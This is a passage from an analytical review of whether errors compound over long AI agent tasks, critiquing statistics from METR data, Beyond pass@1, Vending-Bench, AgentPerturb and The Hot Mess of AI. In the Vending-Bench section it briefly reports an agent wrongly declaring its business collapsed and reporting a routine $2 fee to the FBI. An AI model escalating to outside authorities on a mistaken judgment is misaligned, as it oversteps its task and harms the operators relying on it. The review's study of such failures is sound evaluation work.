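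The calculation also assumes that METR's formula describes the single-run curve well, and that whether METR repeated a task did not depend on the task's results in a way that distorts the comparison. The Weibull form matters less, because Zhao proves that even without it, a θ below 1 is evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. But a θ below 1 does not show that the hazard rises throughout a task. Zhao also did not correct for calculating so many intervals.

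The rising hazard in the older release is a real pattern in how often runs agree, but its interpretation depends on conditions that nobody has checked. The newer release, which has more tasks and more capable models, provides weaker evidence for the pattern.

### When longer tasks are harder minute for minute

Even if all these statistical assumptions hold, a θ below 1 need not mean that anything goes wrong as a run progresses. That interpretation also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a twenty-minute task is like a ten-minute task that continues for another ten minutes. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

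Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.02 per minute on ten-minute tasks and 0.03 per minute on twenty-minute tasks, because the longer ones involve more demanding ideas. It succeeds on 82 percent of the short tasks and 55 percent of the long ones. Two runs of a short task both succeed 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one long task, so θ is 0.63 and the hazard appears to rise, even though it is constant within each task and no error has made another more likely.

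Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all 26 models and allowed for a nonlinear relationship between difficulty and the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

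This finding makes it hard to argue that the risk of failure accumulates steadily with each minute a task takes a human. If it did, a 30-minute task should be much harder than a 2-minute one, unless the longer tasks happened to be easier per minute. The rival explanation also cannot hold evenly at all lengths, because difficulty grows more slowly than human time between 2 and 30 minutes. This slower growth matters mainly for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay in that range. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the ordinary fit.

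### Cutting the same task at several lengths

Zhao proposes telling the two explanations apart by running the same task many times at several lengths, with each shorter version forming the start of the next. Researchers could take a task with natural checkpoints after ten and twenty minutes of human work, then stop some runs at the first checkpoint and let others continue to the second.

Suppose 80 percent of runs pass the first of two evenly spaced checkpoints. If the hazard is constant and agents do not repair mistakes, 64 percent should pass both. If only 55 percent do, then only 69 percent of the runs that passed the first checkpoint also passed the second, so the second part is riskier than the first. Because all the runs are on one task, a mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot explain the difference.

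The second part might still be harder in itself. Researchers could test this by starting new runs at the first checkpoint, with the earlier work done correctly and no history of doing it. If these runs also succeed 69 percent of the time, the second part is harder in itself. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, something the agents carried over from the first part caused the extra failures. Zhao suggests also planting errors in some runs, which would help separate self-conditioning from a failure to recover.

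Such an experiment would need roughly 600 runs of each version to tell a 55 percent success rate from the predicted 64 percent on a single task, while METR now starts only six runs per task. Sinha and colleagues' adding task already has the right structure, since a long run contains every shorter one, but it involves no tools or lasting environment.

Many realistic tasks are also hard to divide into steps. METR chooses tasks that cannot easily be split into independent pieces, and gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A half-debugged program may have no single correct state at which to test one agent or start another. The experiment would be easiest on work with clear intermediate results, such as processing data in stages, but errors may build up differently there than in tasks that are hard to divide.

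## Whether outcomes vary more as tasks get longer

If small differences between runs build on one another, they have more time to grow in longer tasks, and repeated runs should end in more varied ways. But outcomes can also vary more on longer tasks when every error is independent, so any increase has to be compared with what independent errors would produce.

### The baseline for pass or fail

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance between repeated runs is *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The table shows an agent with an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal error at each step.

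| Steps | Chance of success | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

This agent's error rate is constant, but the variance in its outcomes rises about 25-fold as tasks lengthen to 69 steps, then almost disappears by 500 steps. Someone who tested it only on tasks of up to 69 steps might conclude that its errors compound.

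For a single pass-or-fail task, the success rate determines the variance, so the variance adds no information. Evidence of compounding has to come from how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### A factor that follows from the success rates

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that strong models' outcomes vary more on longer tasks, and that success falls faster with length than it would if errors were independent. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them by estimated human time into four groups of equal size: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) and very long (over two hours).

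Ten open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs in total. One scaffold was a plain loop, and the other added a notepad whose contents went into every prompt. The notepad did not raise any model's partial-credit score on the two groups of longer tasks, and it clearly lowered some models' scores. Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The figures below are for the plain loop.

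Khanal and colleagues define a "variance amplification factor" as the variance of success rates across tasks in the two longer groups divided by the variance in the two shorter groups. The four strongest models scored between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six between 0.26 and 1.26. The researchers conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability.

The average success rates alone nearly reproduce these factors. The fourth column below is the ratio of *p*(1 − *p*) on the longer tasks to *p*(1 − *p*) on the shorter ones.

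| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Ratio of *p*(1 − *p*) | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
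| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

All ten ratios lie within the 95 percent intervals that Khanal and colleagues give for their factors. As tasks get longer, the success rates of strong models drop from near 100 percent towards 50 percent, where the variance is greatest, while those of weak models drop from below 50 percent towards zero. Khanal and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak models, saying that they fail too consistently to vary much.

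They also advise choosing models that combine high success on long tasks with a high factor. This advice can favour the worse model. MiniMax M2.5 has the highest factor because its success falls by almost 11 points on the longer tasks. A model whose success stayed at 93.9 percent would be the better choice, but its factor would be only about 1.

The factor also combines variance between tasks with luck, because each task's success rate is calculated from only three runs. Pass-all-*k* for each length group would help separate the two, but the published tables give only average success.

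### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Average success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 59.8 percent on medium and 50.5 percent on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1 percent on very long ones. To show that success fell faster than independent errors would cause, Khanal and colleagues assumed that long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks, so if its errors were independent, it would succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33.0 percent, of long tasks. It succeeded on only 22.2 percent of them.

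The table shows the same calculation for all ten models. The last column shows the result if long tasks instead take two and a half times as many steps.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks | Predicted, 4 times the steps | Predicted, 2.5 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 84.8% | 74.5% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78.8% | 77.7% | 85.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 81.8% | 77.7% | 85.4% |
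| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 44.4% | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 62.6% | 29.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 37.4% | 31.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

With an assumed ratio of 4, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than independent errors would predict. Only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse, and with 99 tasks in each group, either shortfall could be due to chance. With an assumed ratio of 2.5, eight of the ten did worse than predicted, so the conclusion depends on which ratio is assumed.

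No single ratio seems right, given the step counts in the paper. Fixing a small bug typically took 4 to 6 steps, and adding login security to a web application took 15 to 25, about four times as many. But a short document task took 3 to 5 steps and a long one only 4 to 8. Partial-credit scores fit this difference, falling from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long tasks in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues logged every run, so a test based on actual step counts should be possible.

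Medium tasks give the claim more support. Khanal and colleagues assumed that these take twice as many steps as short ones. On that assumption, Mistral Nemo should have succeeded on 28.6 percent of them, but it succeeded on only 12.1 percent. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted, though GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only 0.2 points. But Mistral Nemo also succeeded on 12.1 percent of long tasks, where compounding errors should have lowered its success rate further, so the medium tasks may simply have been hard for some models.

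Errors may still compound when agents do better than the prediction, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide an error rate that rises within each task.

At a given average error rate, clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs and so raises the chance of getting every step right, as it did in the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed. Khanal and colleagues argue that errors tend to cluster, and they correctly say that this makes the number of errors per run more variable, but they mistakenly conclude that it lowers the chance of getting every step right.

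Khanal and colleagues also found that runs on longer tasks more often ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task. This happened in 1 percent of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on short tasks and 25 percent of its runs on very long ones. They take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. However, when a run fails on the first part of a task, earlier mistakes have had little time to cause new ones, so the long tasks may have been harder from the start. The scaffold also stopped runs at a step limit or after 120,000 tokens of input, and runs on longer tasks are more likely to reach either limit.

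Their measure of "meltdown" has a similar weakness. In effect, it flags any run that uses four or more different tools within five consecutive calls. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, 19 percent on very long tasks, although it was one of the best models. Using four tools in quick succession may be a sign of confusion, but could also be ordinary work. The measure would also miss an agent stuck repeating one call, because its score would be zero.

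### Money, cost and other open-ended outcomes

The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome cannot exceed 0.25, but differences in money, cost and tokens can keep growing without a fixed limit. How they grow gives some information about feedback.

A simple model describes how far a run is from the average run. If *x*(*t*) is that distance after *t* steps, then:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + \text{noise}$$

The noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with variance σ². The number *a* is the share of the existing distance that carries over to the next step. If *a* is below 1, the agent or its environment partly corrects differences. If it is 1, they persist, and if it is above 1, they grow. When all runs start from the same point, the variance after *T* steps is:

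$$\text{Var}(x(T)) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2T}}{1-a^2}$$

For *a* = 1, the variance is *T*σ². The table gives it in units of σ².

| *a* | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 16 | 1,270 | 169,000 |

The variance rises with length in all three cases, so here too a rise does not prove that differences compound. The cases are hard to tell apart after 10 steps but very different after 100. If the variance levels off, something is correcting the differences, and if it grows in a straight line, they are adding up.

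Accelerating growth is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent running a shop finds a different supplier on the first day of each run and then earns a different but constant daily profit. The gaps between runs grow in proportion to time, so the variance grows with the square of time, even though no difference has caused another. A business that reinvests its profits can also have an *a* above 1 without the agent making any mistakes. Reinvestment multiplies small differences in wealth, so we can learn little about the model's reasoning from this growth.

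### One vending machine, five runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agents emailed suppliers, stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash, for up to 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218. Its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476, so the other four averaged about $2,650. A person who tried the task once finished with $844.

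Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, which produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents turned to unrelated actions instead. In its shortest run, Claude decided that the business had collapsed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

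The failed run lost only $24. Most of the spread came from successful runs continuing to sell while failed ones sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run out of five, and the other four failed within a few days. This pattern is more like the shop with different suppliers, where an early event sets the daily profit, than like a gap that compounds.

Backlund and Petersson also plotted the spread by simulated day. Runs ended on different days, so the plots include fewer runs on later days and cannot show clearly how the spread grew.

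Some failed runs recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later it found that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock them, and it went on to make some sales. The length of the history does not explain the failures well. Across nine models, the day the agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped.

All these models are now old. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A slide by its developer, Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. Runs this long would be good for measuring how differences grow, but the benchmark's headline score is the average final balance over five runs, which doesn't show how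 much the runs differ.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that this average was about $5,700 for Claude Fable 5. That figure could come from five similar runs, or from four runs that end with $7,000 and one that ends with the $500 it started with.

Large swings within a single run are not evidence of a large spread between runs, because other runs could follow the same path. In *CEO-Bench*'s simulation, the best Claude Fable 5 run began with $1 million, fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent invested, and ended with $12.6 million.

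*AhaBench* (2026) collects more useful data in a similar vending simulation. It runs each model with five random seeds and records how fast each run earns money in the first 90 days and the last 90. If the runs earn at similar rates early on and very different rates later, their differences are still growing. If the rates differ from the start and each run's rate then stays the same, an early split is the better explanation.

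### A few runs that use far more tokens

Token use also has no natural upper limit, and a few runs can account for most of its variance. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one piece of information in each task, such as the user's request or a tool's description, by removing something the agent needed, adding something irrelevant, or inserting something false.

Xu and colleagues compared 279 pairs of altered and unaltered runs and found that the typical length barely changed. Across types of alteration, the median ratio of altered to unaltered ranged from 0.82 to 1.11 for tool calls, turns and tokens. But when they inserted false information or altered the context carried over from earlier conversation, the mean ratio for input tokens was close to 2, with a standard deviation close to 6. They attribute this to a few runs that seemed to be stuck in loops.

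Just a few such runs can produce these figures. If 36 of 37 runs use the same number of tokens as before and one uses 38 times as many, the mean ratio is exactly 2 and the standard deviation is exactly 6.

The scaffold resends the history at every step, so if each step adds about the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run only a little over six times as long would then use 38 times the input. Some of the extreme spread in tokens therefore comes from this resending.

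These results do not show how much identical runs vary, because Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task once. A mean ratio above 1 can also arise by chance. If two runs each use either 1 or 4 units with equal probability, the ratio between them averages 1.56, although neither tends to use more. Comparing average token use avoids this problem. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs on altered tasks used 73 percent more tokens on average than successful runs on the originals, while the median was almost unchanged.

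### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The measurements used at least 30 samples per question and covered models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The tasks included SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

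For a single software test that a model passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*. A test passed in 24 of 30 runs has a share of 0.8, and one passed in 6 of 30 has a share of 0.2, although the variance is 0.16 for both. Over many tests, the share can be read as the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed. A higher share means that failures are less repeatable, but it does not necessarily mean that outcomes vary more overall.

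The share of error due to variance was higher on questions where models reasoned longer and on coding tasks where they took more actions. Models also did worse on the questions that took longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues report that bias and variance both rose with length, and that variance rose faster.

A second comparison holds the question fixed by splitting the samples for each question or coding task at the median length. Average accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were clearly less consistent, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Since total error was similar, the variance itself was also greater. This is the best evidence here that longer runs of the same task have more varied outcomes.

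These results do not show that length causes the variation. A model's uncertainty may cause both longer reasoning and more varied answers. On GPQA, the samples also used different worked examples in the prompt, which could affect both. In the coding tasks, some long runs may have reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour, which would mix unfinished work with completed fixes.

Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues makes it less likely that length alone raises the share of variance. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy rose and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If all extra reasoning added random error that the model could not correct, a larger budget should have had the opposite effect. They suggest that the extra reasoning lets models fix their earlier mistakes.

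An experiment with small models tested the effect of length more directly. The models were trained to imitate an optimisation program, which searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model worked from its own earlier steps, for up to 2,048 steps, so the task stayed the same as the run got longer. The share of variance rose with the number of steps for every model, though it levelled off at a lower value for smaller models once they stopped making progress. The variation came from different starting points, because the models always chose the top-scoring token. The experiment shows that variation can build up when a model acts on its own output, but these models had no tools or error messages to help them correct their mistakes.

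Hägele and colleagues argue that variation usually accumulates unless something corrects it. One correction is to average several answers to the same question. When they did this with o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting on a live system, because the agent usually cannot return the system to its earlier state for another attempt.
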